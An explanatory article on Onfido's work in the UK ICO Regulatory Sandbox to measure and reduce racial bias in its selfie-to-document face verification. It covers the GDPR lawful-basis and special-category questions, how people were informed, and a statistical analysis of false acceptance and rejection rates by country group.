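# Onfido in the UK ICO Regulatory Sandbox: testing and reducing bias in face matching

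## The identity check, the bias problem and the sandbox project

Onfido is a British company that checks people's identities remotely for other businesses. It examines a photograph of an identity document and compares the face on it with a selfie. Entrust, an American security company, bought Onfido in 2024. Onfido suspected that its face-matching software worked less well for people of some races, and it wanted to use photographs of its clients' customers to test and retrain the software. From July 2019 to August 2020, it worked with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, on how to do this lawfully.

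The work took place in the ICO's Regulatory Sandbox, a free advice service for organisations that want to use personal data in new ways. Onfido's researchers published a paper on their experiments in February 2020, and the ICO published its own account, the exit report, that November. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026).

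### From selfie to decision

The ICO's exit report, *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), uses the example of someone opening a bank account on a phone. The bank asks for a picture of an identity document and one of the customer's face, and passes both to Onfido. Some clients build Onfido's camera screen into their apps because it helps to get sharp images. They often restyle it so that the customer never sees Onfido's name.

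Onfido then runs two checks. In the document check, it looks for signs of forgery, such as the wrong fonts or digital tampering. In the facial similarity check, it compares the face on the document with the selfie or short video, and looks for tricks such as a mask or a morphed image. Human analysts back up the software where necessary and where the client has asked for them.

Comparing the two faces is called face verification. The software makes a one-to-one comparison to check whether two images show the same person, without searching a database to identify them. It gives the pair a similarity score and treats the faces as the same person's if the score is above a set threshold. Somebody has to choose how much likeness is enough, because two photographs of the same person are never identical. For example, the passport picture may be nine years old and the selfie badly lit.

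Onfido sends the bank a report with detailed results and a recommendation. The bank, which may have other information, then decides whether to open the account. The ICO thought it highly likely that a client would put significant weight on a failed check and turn the person away, though it said the client should first take a further step, such as asking for more information. An error in the software can therefore lead to someone being refused an account, even though the bank makes the formal decision.

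### Two errors and whom they harm

A false acceptance happens when the software matches two different people. It harms the bank as well as the person impersonated, who is typically the owner of a stolen passport. A thief who looks enough like the passport photograph opens an account in the owner's name, and the owner may not find out until the debts arrive.

A false rejection happens when the software fails to match a person with their own document. An honest customer then cannot get the account. They at least know that something went wrong, though perhaps not why.

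A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. No threshold can eliminate both errors as long as the software gives some pairs of photos of different people a higher similarity score than some pairs of photos of the same person.

Racial bias can affect either error, because one threshold usually applies to everybody while the scores may differ between groups. If the software distinguishes West African faces less well than European ones, two West African strangers will score above the threshold more often than two European strangers, and a stolen Nigerian passport will be easier to misuse than a stolen French one. If the software gives genuine West African customers lower scores when it compares them with their own documents, it will reject them more often. The ICO described the project's aim mainly as letting people use the services of Onfido's clients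 in all cases where they should be able to, which concerns false rejection. A company that counted only its rejected customers would miss the false acceptances that allow impersonation.

According to the ICO, Onfido recognised when it entered the sandbox that its technology was probably not responding equally to everyone, given how widely human faces vary. The ICO called this a common problem in facial recognition that persists unless someone makes a specific effort to measure and reduce it.

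Overall accuracy does not reveal bias between groups. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 honest customers belong to a group with a 1% rejection rate, and the other 1,000 belong to a group with a 5% rate. The software rejects 140 people, or 1.4%, which looks fine. Members of the smaller group are five times as likely to be rejected, but nobody can see this without knowing which group each customer belongs to.

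### Why the law makes this hard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law, applied in the UK throughout the project, and the UK has kept its own version since. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a passport photograph. Four of its terms matter here.

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor uses the data on the controller's instructions. When Onfido checks a new customer for a bank, the bank is normally the controller and Onfido is the processor.

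A controller needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for any use of personal data. Consent is the best known of several, and the controller has to choose one that fits what it is doing.

Special category data get further protection under Article 9. They include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and biometric data (such as face measurements) when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely. Article 9 forbids the use of special category data unless one of its listed conditions applies, and the controller also needs a lawful basis.

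Onfido's researchers could not tell from unlabelled selfies which groups the software served worse. They had to label the images by group, and these labels could themselves reveal race. In their plan, the ICO and Onfido asked whether adding a label would turn an ordinary image into special category data. The ICO also said that the technology should be fair and inclusive to comply with equality and human rights law, so Onfido had a legal reason to look for bias even though the law restricted the data it needed to do so.

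Onfido already trained its software on images from its clients' checks, because matching a selfie to a phone snapshot of a document is an unusual task and realistic examples improve performance. Using these images created a further complication, because the people in them had provided them for purposes such as opening an account. Onfido mostly had no direct dealings with these people, and in most cases did not have an email address for them.

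### What the sandbox offered

The ICO's sandbox offered companies help with applying the existing law, without relaxing it. Other regulators often use the word "sandbox" for a scheme in which companies test products under relaxed rules for a limited time.

The ICO asked for views on the sandbox idea in autumn 2018 and opened applications for a trial round, the beta phase, in March 2019. It received 65 applications and chose ten participants, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021). Applicants had to show that their product used personal data innovatively and would have a demonstrable public benefit. The product also had to fall in a difficult or "grey area" of data protection law, and Onfido's problem easily met this test. The other nine participants included Heathrow Airport, which wanted to use facial recognition at check-in and boarding gates, and the Greater London Authority,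 which wanted to combine health, social and crime data to reduce violence.

Each participant got its own plan, workshops with ICO staff and informal advice, which the ICO calls "steers". It also got what the ICO calls "regulatory comfort" or "comfort from enforcement". According to Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019), the ICO promised not to take immediate enforcement action if a participant inadvertently broke data protection law while developing its product in the sandbox.

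The ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, a later version of the letter that participants sign, gives the details of this modest promise. The ICO would talk to the participant before deciding on any action, and would probably take none if the participant had tried to identify and reduce the risks, reported any breach at once, acted on the ICO's advice, stopped the offending use of data and dealt promptly with the ICO's concerns. Participants must still comply with the law in full throughout. The ICO's advice does not bind the courts, and the ICO can change its mind. A place in the sandbox is not an endorsement either, and the ICO's guide for applicants, *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful*, forbids participants to promote a product as "ICO-approved". Participants must also report serious data breaches within 72 hours, as other organisations must.

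Two other terms in the ICO's letter affect how much readers can rely on an exit report. The ICO bases its advice on what the participant tells it, and warns that its feedback is not "a full examination or audit". The participant sees a draft of the exit report and can comment on it before publication. If Onfido's 2019 letter had similar terms, Onfido's exit report is good evidence of how the ICO reads the law but much weaker evidence of how well Onfido's software works.

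The sandbox is still running, and the ICO's *Latest news* page for it lists a new participant in February 2026. A version with exemptions from data protection rules is still a proposal. The ICO (2026) told ministers in January that it had funding to design one, for live tests that the rules do not currently permit. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reported that the ICO concluded in July that the idea was feasible but needed new legislation. Onfido had no such exemption, so whatever it did with the photographs had to be lawful under the ordinary rules.

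### The plan and how it changed

The ICO accepted Onfido on 1 July 2019 and appointed a senior case officer, who visited the company on 30 July to start on a plan. Neal Cohen, Onfido's director of privacy, agreed the plan, and the sandbox's advisory group approved it on 9 September. It had five objectives:

1. Label the data. Onfido would work out which labels it needed, whether people or software should apply them, and whether they changed the legal status of the images.
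2. Measure the software's performance on each group in a labelled set of images.
3. Experiment with different methods of reducing any bias that turned up.
4. Measure again, on a different labelled set.
5. Monitor the software from then on, and repeat the earlier steps as necessary.

The fresh images in the fourth objective matter because a model can improve on the pictures its developers used to adjust it without improving on others. A second test on the same set could therefore overstate the improvement. The fifth objective reflects the fact that companies retrain such software repeatedly, and a bias removed in one round can return in the next.

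The original plan was mostly a research programme, with one legal question about the labels. The harder legal questions, which soon emerged, were about the supply chain. A customer gives a photograph to a bank, the bank passes it to Onfido, and Onfido pools it with photographs from other clients to improve a product that it sells to all of them. It was unclear whether Onfido was still just following the bank's instructions when it did this, who had to tell the customer about the research, and who had to deal with any objection. These questions aren't specific to bias testing, and the ICO acknowledged that they went beyond the project's original scope, but it widened the project to include them. Onfido and the ICO started with the question of who was the controller, at a workshop at the ICO's offices in December 2019. The ICO concluded that Onfido probably was a controller when it used the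 images for research.

Onfido's research paper came out in February 2020, while the legal work was still under way. The following month, in *Combining privacy and innovation*, Ian Hulme (2020), the ICO's director of regulatory assurance, reported on the sandbox's first six months. He wrote that the regulator was still "consolidating our thinking" on the right basis for using special category data to assess racial bias in facial recognition. The ICO later advised Onfido on this, but the exit report has no date for the advice, so it is unclear whether the researchers had it when they labelled their images.

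Onfido and the ICO finished the last piece of work in August 2020. The exit report is dated September 2020, and the ICO announced it on 5 November. In the announcement, *ICO regulatory sandbox*, Chris Taylor (2020), the ICO's head of assurance, wrote that Onfido's work "ensures that its product is fair and inclusive for all users". That claim goes well beyond the exit report, where the ICO said only that Onfido had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly and that, for this research project alone, it "appears likely" to have complied with the law. The ICO mentioned no test of the software by its own staff.

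## Finding a lawful basis for bias testing

### Who answers for the photographs

Clients usually treat an AI supplier as their processor, and the ICO thought this was often correct. But when Onfido pools photographs from many clients to train its software, no client tells it how to combine the images or which methods to try. The ICO therefore thought Onfido was probably a controller while developing its technology, even though its clients benefit from the result.

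This applied to all of Onfido's training, not just the work on bias. In its guidance on biometric data, the ICO (2024) later advised more generally that a provider that uses personal information for its own purposes is likely to be a controller when it does so.

As a controller, Onfido needed its own lawful basis and could not rely on the bank's. It told the ICO that it trained only on data from clients that had agreed to this and had guaranteed that they had given their customers the necessary information. Onfido's researchers then selected the images they needed and moved them to a secure area of the company's cloud servers.

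### The legitimate interests test

The ICO advised that legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, was probably the most suitable lawful basis. To rely on it, a controller has to identify an interest of its own or someone else's, show that using the data is necessary to pursue that interest, and weigh the benefit against the effect on the people concerned. The controller cannot use this basis if those people's interests or rights outweigh the interest it is pursuing.

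As part of a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of using data in a particular way, Onfido weighed its need for large datasets against two risks. One was that people in the dataset might later go through another Onfido check and be assessed by software trained partly on their own photographs. The other was security, because keeping photographs instead of deleting them leaves them open to theft. On security, Onfido pointed to its secure research area and said that it never kept images for research longer than the client had specified for the client's own purposes. People could also object, and the client could then delete their data from Onfido's systems.

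The risk about later checks is a strange one to weigh, because leaving someone out of the dataset would not protect them from it. Onfido uses the retrained software on everyone who takes a check, including people whose photographs were never in the dataset.

Necessity deserves more attention than the exit report gives it. According to the ICO's 2024 guidance, "necessary" means more than useful, and a controller cannot claim necessity if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. Onfido argued that its unusual task called for realistic images. But LexisNexis, which sells a competing service called IDVerse, tells users that it does not develop, improve or train its models on their personal information. A company can evidently sell identity checks without doing so, though its software might be less accurate, or less fair between groups, than it would be with users' photographs.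 Onfido's case is also stronger for measuring bias than for training, since it is hard to find out how a service treats its users without studying them.

The balancing test depends heavily on what people expect. The ICO says in the same guidance that people's interests are likely to prevail if they would not reasonably expect the use of their data. Someone who has never heard of Onfido is unlikely to expect it to study their passport photograph, unless the bank has told them.

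The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, part of its guidance on AI, tells organisations that reuse data for bias work to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. If they collected the data on the basis of consent, they need fresh consent even for a compatible purpose. The exit report contains no such analysis. This could matter a good deal, because the ICO regards explicit consent as the most suitable condition for many biometric checks, and a bank that follows this advice may have collected its customers' photographs on that basis.

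### Why the faces and the labels differ

Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it into something that can uniquely identify a person or confirm who they are, such as a set of face measurements. Even then, Article 9 applies only if the purpose is to uniquely identify someone.

When Onfido checks a bank's customer, the purpose is to identify someone, so the bank needs an Article 9 condition. Onfido produces the same kind of measurements when it trains its software, but the ICO found that Onfido did not appear to use them to identify anyone. The ICO therefore thought the training measurements were unlikely to be special category data.

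The drafting history supports this reading. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a case about police use of live facial recognition in South Wales, the court noted that the GDPR's drafters had apparently added the phrase about unique identification to limit when Article 9 applies. But the court took this history from the Information Commissioner's submissions, so it isn't independent support for the regulator's view.

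Legal scholars have criticised the law as narrow and unclear. In a chapter published by the AI Now Institute (2023), Els Kindt of KU Leuven pointed out that the GDPR's definition of biometric data excludes stored facial images that have not yet been technically processed, whereas the international technical standard includes them. She added that experts consider the definition contrary to the general understanding of the term. Czarnocki, Jasserand and Kindt wrote that ambiguities in the definition, in Article 9 and in the GDPR's introductory text have led to differing interpretations and legal uncertainty. Another regulator or a court could therefore reach a different conclusion from the ICO's about the same training data, although these criticisms do not show that the ICO misread the law.

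The difficulty is that training a face matcher involves the same sort of comparison as the live service, even though Onfido's researchers wanted to correct the software, not to decide anything about the person. In its 2024 guidance, the ICO says that anyone using a biometric recognition system is processing special category data, even if the system finds no match and even if the user doesn't need to know who the person is. Read strictly, this guidance could cover a test run.

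In the same guidance, the ICO illustrates the research condition for special category biometric data with a company that uses a set of face images to find and reduce bias in its facial recognition system. The company checks that the system is equally accurate for all ages and genders. Age and gender are not special category data, so this example also suggests that the ICO treats the face data as special category data, because the company would not need the condition otherwise.

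In its AI guidance, the ICO leans the other way. It says that biometric data used to test for and reduce discrimination "may not come under Article 9", provided that nobody uses the data to confirm the identity of people in the dataset or to make decisions about those people. This describes Onfido's position almost exactly, but "may not" is about as uncertain as "unlikely" was in 2020.

The ICO took a stricter view of the group labels. Onfido labelled each image by the country that issued the identity document, so someone with a French passport was labelled "French/European". The ICO thought these labels would probably reveal racial or ethnic origin and were therefore special category data. Under the ICO's AI guidance, information that an organisation deliberately infers about someone's origin is special category data even if the inference is wrong, so it made no legal difference that country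 is only a rough guide to ethnicity. Onfido planned to use finer categories later, and the ICO told it to keep reassessing whether they were special category data.

### The equality of opportunity condition

Onfido therefore needed an Article 9 condition for the labels. The ICO suggested Article 9(2)(g), which covers uses that are necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and have a basis in law. The public interest was preventing discrimination, which Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits. The basis in law was the equality of opportunity condition in paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

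Paragraph 8 lets an organisation use certain data if it needs them to identify, or keep under review, whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. It must do so with a view to promoting or maintaining that equality. There are three limits:

- The organisation cannot use the data for measures or decisions about a particular person.
- The use must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or substantial distress.
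- A person can stop the use of their own data by giving the controller written notice and a reasonable period to comply.

Onfido also needed an "appropriate policy document", which briefly sets out how a controller complies with the law and how long it keeps the data. The ICO told Onfido to document how it met each requirement of paragraph 8 as well.

The condition in paragraph 8 covers only data revealing racial or ethnic origin, data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, health data, and data about sexual orientation. It does not cover biometric data, so it can apply to the label on a photograph but not to the face measurements that the software extracts from it. The ICO's advice on using the labels is therefore enough only if the ICO is right that those measurements are not special category data during training. If a court decided that they were, Onfido would need a different condition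 for them.

It is also debatable whether paragraph 8 covers retraining. Measuring error rates by group is plainly a way of identifying unequal treatment, but promoting equality appears in the paragraph as the reason for monitoring, not as a separate permitted use. On a strict reading, Onfido could use the labels to discover that its software worked badly for West Africans, but not to choose training images to fix the problem. A more generous reading allows both, because monitoring would be pointless if nobody could act on the results. The ICO took the generous view without arguing for it, and recommended the condition for "measuring and mitigating" bias. The example in its AI guidance is more cautious. An organisation collects the religious beliefs of a sample of job applicants to check whether its CV-scoring software disadvantages some of them, but the example does not mention using the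 data to correct the software.

Retraining seems compatible with the ban on decisions about individuals. The ICO says in its AI guidance that retraining a model on more diverse data does not involve directly making decisions about anyone. It also says that paragraph 8 cannot justify using a protected characteristic in the decision itself. On this reasoning, Onfido could use group labels to improve one model for everybody, but could not rely on paragraph 8 to set each customer's threshold according to their origin.

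### Would the research condition have been safer?

Article 9(2)(j), together with paragraph 4 of Schedule 1, permits using special category data for research. This basis would avoid both difficulties, because it is not restricted to four types of data and a retraining experiment fits more naturally under research than under review. The research must be in the public interest and not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

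In its AI guidance, the ICO uses this condition for a task very close to Onfido's, in which a university researcher assigns racial labels to an existing set of faces to find out whether facial recognition systems perform differently on people of different origins. The ICO did not explain in the exit report why it had recommended the equality condition to Onfido. The reason may be that Onfido is a company improving its own product, although the company in the ICO's 2024 biometric example is also improving its own product.

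The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since strengthened the case for relying on the research condition, because it defines scientific research to include commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific. Onfido's published experiments would have a good claim to that description, and a stronger one than routine retraining every few months.

### Informing people who have never heard of Onfido

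People can object to the research only if they know about it, and Onfido could rarely tell them itself. The ICO noted that some documents, such as driving licences, carry a postal address that Onfido could in principle extract and write to, but did not ask it to.

Onfido instead relied mainly on its clients to tell customers about the research. Its contracts required them to do this and to guarantee that they had. Onfido also put reminders in the technical documentation that clients use, and displayed its own privacy notice on its website. It was considering checking whether new clients were likely to keep their promise, for example by verifying that they had an up-to-date privacy policy.

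A customer who wanted to object, or to see or delete their data, could contact Onfido. Onfido would ask them to identify themselves, work out which client had requested the check, and put them in touch with that client. The client would then use its own controls to stop Onfido using the data. Onfido said this was because it held data as a controller too briefly to deal with most requests itself.

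The ICO concluded that Onfido was making a "substantial effort" to inform people and that its process for handling requests was likely to satisfy the law. It identified no further steps for Onfido to take, but said it was still developing its thinking on privacy notices in complex AI supply chains.

This was a lenient judgement. The process works if the client informs its customers, the customers read the information, and the client acts on any objection. The exit report doesn't give figures on how many clients informed their customers or how many people objected. The process also does not match paragraph 8, under which a person stops the use of their data by writing to the controller, which for the research was Onfido. Once a customer had written to Onfido and a reasonable period had passed, Onfido could no longer rely on paragraph 8 for that person's data, whether or not the client had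 acted.

Onfido's director of privacy knew that such arrangements could be weak. His paper *The Ethical Use of Personal Data to Build Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Cohen, 2020), published during the sandbox project, used remote identity checks as a case study of how companies build AI from personal data, and argued that they must do more to protect the people involved. According to Biometric Update's *Privacy as a human right gets lip service*, he wrote that AI developers commonly pass responsibility for privacy to the organisations that deploy the product, and that companies rarely police the privacy clauses in their contracts. He proposed that where people cannot opt in, developers should use their data only for technology that meets a legitimate societal need. He also wanted people to have the information and means to make choices at every stage of the supply chain, a higher standard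 than the ICO applied to Onfido.

Asking for consent would not necessarily solve the problem. Onfido's undated *Consent to process biometric data and sensitive data* lists both verifying the customer's identity and improving Onfido's services as purposes. If the customer does not consent, Onfido does not complete the check, and the customer has to ask Onfido's client for another way to prove their identity. Kak (2023), in *The State of Play and Open Questions for the Future*, warned that people may have no real choice about verification when they need it to access essential services.

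In *How AI is being used to verify real identities online* (2022), a guest article on the website of the trade association techUK, Onfido complained that the law might require its clients to describe in detail how Onfido used data for testing and research. It asked for more flexibility, explicit legal recognition of such work, and confirmation that consent was not the only possible basis. The ICO had already advised in 2020 that Onfido could probably rely on legitimate interests, but such advice does not bind a court as a statute would.

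### How Onfido reported the advice

The ICO found that Onfido had probably complied with the law, but this finding did not cover the company's general training for accuracy. The advice on legitimate interests and face data did apply to that training.

When Onfido announced the exit report, it wrote that the ICO "has concluded" that biometric data are not special category data when the processing does not require anyone's unique identification. It said that training its AI on biometric data was therefore "not subject to heightened restrictions under GDPR". The ICO's summary says only that special category status was "unlikely". The body of the exit report is firmer, stating that the data "should not be regarded" as special category, but this depends on the observation that Onfido "does not appear" to use them for identification. Onfido thus presented a qualified opinion about its own methods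 as a settled rule about biometric data. It was more careful about the labels, keeping the word "likely" when it reported which condition applied to them.

### The law and Onfido's practice in 2026

All the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force. According to the ICO's AI guidance, there is still no Article 9 condition specifically for finding and correcting discrimination in AI systems, so British companies must continue to rely on conditions written for other purposes. The ICO is reviewing its biometric guidance because of the Act, according to a notice on its *Biometric recognition* page. The review may resolve the conflict over test data.

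Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the special category data afterwards. The Act sorts biometric systems by risk, as IAPP's *Biometrics in the EU* describes, and its list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Article 10(5) as adopted would therefore probably not have covered Onfido's selfie check. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.

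Onfido's current practice still broadly follows the ICO's advice. Entrust's *Identity Verification Services Product Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 2 July, names Onfido Ltd as the controller for developing the software. It gives legitimate interests as the lawful basis, and substantial public interest as the main ground for using data that could reveal racial or ethnic origin, including to measure and reduce bias. The notice covers users in the UK and the European Economic Area but cites no statute for the public interest ground. Paragraph 8 can provide that statutory basis only under UK law, so where the EU's GDPR applies, Entrust needs a basis in EU or member state law.

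Users can now send objections about the research directly to the company, as they could under Onfido's *Privacy Policy* (2024). But two of the safeguards that Onfido described to the ICO look weaker. In the 2024 policy, Onfido said it used customers' data for development only with its clients' permission. The only condition in Entrust's notice is that the law must not prohibit the use, though Entrust may still ask for permission in its contracts. Onfido also assured the ICO that it never kept images for research longer than its clients specified. Entrust now says it keeps data for its own purposes for as long as those purposes require, up to any legal maximum.

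## Labelling the images and measuring the bias

### The photographs and their labels

Onfido's researchers worked with 6.8 million selfie-document pairs from the company's own identity checks. According to *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020), these pairs are harder to match than a selfie and the digital portrait on a passport's chip, because each document picture is a photograph of a printed photograph, often with a hologram or a pattern across the face. Onfido did not release the images, citing its data protection obligations, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on the same data.

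The group labels came from the documents. Software recognised the type of document and read the issuing country and the holder's gender from it, and people labelled some images by hand. The researchers merged countries with too few images, which left 30 groups under six headings:

| Heading | Groups | Share of training pairs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 11, including France and Poland | 61.0% | 4.1 million |
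| America | 6, including Brazil and the USA | 15.1% | 1.0 million |
| Asia | 7, including China and India | 4.7% | 320,000 |
| Africa | 4: Nigeria, South Africa, North Africa and the rest | 0.5% | 34,000 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0.3% | 20,000 |
| Unknown | 1 | 18.3% | 1.2 million |

The imbalance follows Onfido's business, which was mostly in Europe and the US, according to Biometric Update's *Onfido and Trueface work to remove bias from facial recognition technologies*. The researchers attributed the missing countries to "various operational reasons". If only one in 50 of the unknown documents were African, Africa's share would rise from 0.5% to almost 0.9%.

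The test used a separate set of images that Onfido had collected later. It had 20,000 pairs with the same geographic mix as the training data, plus 1,000 pairs from each country group. Without the extra pairs, the test would have included only about 100 African documents. Slides from October 2020, also called *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, 2020), list 100,000 test pairs and do not explain the difference.

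Neither Onfido nor the ICO explained why the company labelled images by issuing country instead of judging ethnicity from faces. Convenience was probably one reason, since Bruveris listed only country and gender as the available information. Country is also a recorded fact, while people may disagree about someone's ethnicity. The researchers were wary of guessing personal traits, and chose not to have software infer the missing genders, partly to limit their use of sensitive data.

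### How the errors are counted

Onfido's software turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures the distance between two embeddings. A short distance means a high similarity, so the software accepts a pair when the squared distance is below a threshold, θ. Suppose there are $M$ people, and let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between person $i$'s selfie and person $j$'s document photograph. The false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR), as Bruveris and colleagues define them, are:

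$$FAR(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } i \neq j \text{ and } D_{ij} < \theta}{M(M-1)}$$

$$FRR(\theta) = \frac{\text{number of people with } D_{ii} \geq \theta}{M}$$

For the FAR, the researchers compare every selfie with everybody else's document and calculate the share that the software accepts. For the FRR, they compare each selfie with its owner's document and calculate the share that the software rejects. A thousand people therefore provide 999,000 tests of false acceptance but only 1,000 of false rejection.

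The same threshold θ can produce different error rates in different groups because their distances differ. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) calls a difference between groups in the scores "differential performance" and a difference in their error rates at a particular threshold "differential outcomes".

### Better overall, but less equal

The researchers started with a model that others had trained on a public collection of celebrity photographs. It scored 99.77% on a standard face-matching benchmark, but on Onfido's images it rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs when the threshold was set for an overall FAR of 1 in 100,000. The researchers then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on their own 6.8 million pairs. At the same overall FAR, the FRR fell to 0.6%.

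Fine-tuning also widened the gaps in false acceptance between continents. Bruveris and colleagues attributed the size of the gaps to the imbalance in the training data. African faces made up 14.5% of the celebrity collection, but African documents made up only 0.5% of Onfido's pairs. The first figure counts people by race and the second by country, so they are only roughly comparable. In a map of the fine-tuned model's embeddings, the African images formed a tight cluster, separate from the main clusters. The gap between genders was smaller than the gaps between continents, with a FAR about twice as high for women as for men.

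The researchers measured the FAR within each continent by comparing 1,000 selfies with 1,000 documents from that continent, a million comparisons in all. An overall FAR of 1 in 100,000 would mean 10 false acceptances per million. African pairs had 100 times the overall rate, or about 1,000 per million, and European pairs had about 1.6 times the overall rate, or 16 per million. The African rate was therefore 63 times the European one.

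Even the European rate was above the overall rate, because the overall figure includes comparisons between people from different continents, whom the software seldom confuses. Bruveris illustrated the effect with a thought experiment in which a gender classifier is added to an unbiased model with a FAR of 10 per million. The classifier is right 99.9% of the time and blocks any match between a man and a woman. The overall FAR halves to 5 per million, although the model is no better at telling two women apart. The FRR rises from 1% to 1.2%, because the classifier sometimes gets one of a person's two photographs wrong.

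The overall FAR also barely reflects the high FAR for people with African documents. In a test set of 20,000 people with Onfido's geographic mix, about 100 would have African documents. Comparisons among those 100 would account for 9,900 of the 400 million comparisons and about 10 of the 4,000 false acceptances. Onfido could therefore have cut the African rate to the European level without visibly changing the overall figure.

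### How precise is the ratio of 63?

The European rate is based on about 16 errors, so chance could have moved it considerably. If the errors were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the European rate would be about 9 to 26 per million, and the ratio could be from about 38 to 110. The true uncertainty is larger because the errors are not independent. Each selfie appears in 1,000 comparisons, so one person with a face that resembles many others could cause several of the 16 errors.

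Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap this large. If the true European rate were 40 per million, the African rate would still be 25 times higher. It is fairer to describe the result as "dozens of times higher" than as "63 times higher", which suggests more precision than the test can support.

Small gaps need more caution. Bruveris and colleagues argued that even twofold differences in FAR between countries were genuine, because matching country A's selfies with country B's documents gave almost the same rate as the reverse. But the same people probably supplied both the selfies and the documents, so both rates would depend on the same faces. A different thousand people might have produced different rates that matched each other just as closely.

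An experiment in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) inadvertently shows how easily such gaps can arise. Alsayed grouped the people in a public face dataset by the first letter of their names and reported false acceptance rates of 5% for A to F and 10% for S to Z, although there is no obvious reason for a face matcher to be biased by first letter. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a review of how researchers report tests of face, voice and iris matching, found that representative verification studies usually give their headline results without confidence intervals.

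### What the country labels miss

A French passport holder of African descent counts as European in Onfido's data. The ICO thought the labels revealed enough about ethnicity to need legal protection, but the labels are only a rough measure of it.

The low European rate could therefore hide a high rate for a minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people with European documents were of African descent, and the software confused them with one another as often as it confused holders of African documents with one another. The 9,900 comparisons among them would then produce about 10 of Europe's 16 false acceptances.

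The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had also used geography in its 2019 tests, grouping people by sex, age, and race or country of birth. Country of birth would group a French citizen born in Senegal differently from Onfido's label, but it would still group that person's French-born children under France.

Another option is to have people declare their own race or colour, as they did for *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark. On its hardest images, the software identified white people most reliably, followed by black and mixed-race people, and did worse on those in the "yellow" (East Asian) and indigenous categories. Onfido would have labelled all of them "Brazil". The benchmark tests searches of a database, not one-to-one checks, so the results do not apply directly to Onfido's product, but they show that accuracy can differ between racial groups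 within one country, which cannot be measured using country labels alone.

Grouping people by continent is even cruder. In a later version of Onfido's model, the FAR was about 80 per million for Asia as a whole but about 500 per million within China.

The gap may also have causes other than ethnicity. Bruveris and colleagues named camera quality and document security features as possible factors, and said that separating them from ethnicity remained an open question. People in poorer countries may have cheaper phones, and a country's documents share a design. But poor images more obviously explain false rejections than false acceptances. In slides on image quality, Sirotin (2021) noted that lower quality reduces the similarity scores of two pictures of the same person, which makes it harder for genuine customers to pass.

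Camera quality is also partly tied to race. Sirotin added that demographic traits may affect the picture itself, through the way a face interacts with the camera's sensor. A camera that exposes pale skin well may lose detail in dark skin. Onfido could have learned more by comparing people of African descent who held French passports with those who held Nigerian ones, but this would have required ethnicity labels.

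### Impersonation or access?

The largest gap Onfido reported was in false acceptance, the error that allows impersonation, although the ICO presented the project as a matter of access to services. At Onfido's test threshold, a random person from Africa who used a stranger's African document would pass the face comparison about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with about once in 63,000 for the European equivalent. Thieves would succeed more often in both cases if they chose documents whose owners looked like them.

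This does not show that honest African customers had trouble opening accounts. Bruveris and colleagues plotted false rejection by continent but did not discuss any differences. If a bank reacted to fraud by applying a stricter threshold to African documents, however, more of their genuine owners would be rejected.

Even a full set of false rejection rates would miss some people who cannot pass the check, because Onfido's formula covers only pairs of usable images. It excludes customers whose faces the software cannot find and those who give up after several blurred selfies. *Beyond ROC-AUC* distinguishes between errors in comparing two images and errors of the whole system, which include failures to capture an image. The whole-system error rate is the better measure of access. Researchers often treat the stages before comparison as a separate subject, and *Review of Demographic Bias in Face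 Recognition* (2025) leaves out face detection and image quality.

### Measuring the gap today

NIST's latest one-to-one tests still show demographic gaps, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, but testers now have a common standard for measuring them, ISO/IEC 19795-10, which dates from 2024. No such standard existed when Onfido did its work, or two years later, according to *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022). The standard uses the terms "false match rate", which *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, treats as another name for the FAR, and "false non-match rate", which corresponds to the FRR in Onfido's formula.

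Onfido used one threshold for all groups, as the standard recommends. Some researchers instead pick the best threshold for each group and then compare accuracy. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) strongly advises against this method because it makes systems look fairer than they are. With Onfido's single threshold, the African rate was 63 times the European one, but a separate, stricter threshold for African documents could have removed that gap in the reported results.

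According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the standard requires testers to report both the differences and the ratios between groups for both kinds of error, but does not prescribe a single fairness score. Onfido's numbers show why both measures are useful. The African and European FARs differ by a factor of 63, but by only 0.1 percentage points. If the FRR were 0.6% for Europeans and 1.2% for Africans, the ratio would be only 2, but the difference would be 0.6 percentage points. The disparity in false acceptance would then be much larger when measured by ratio, while the disparity in false rejection would be six times larger when measured by difference.

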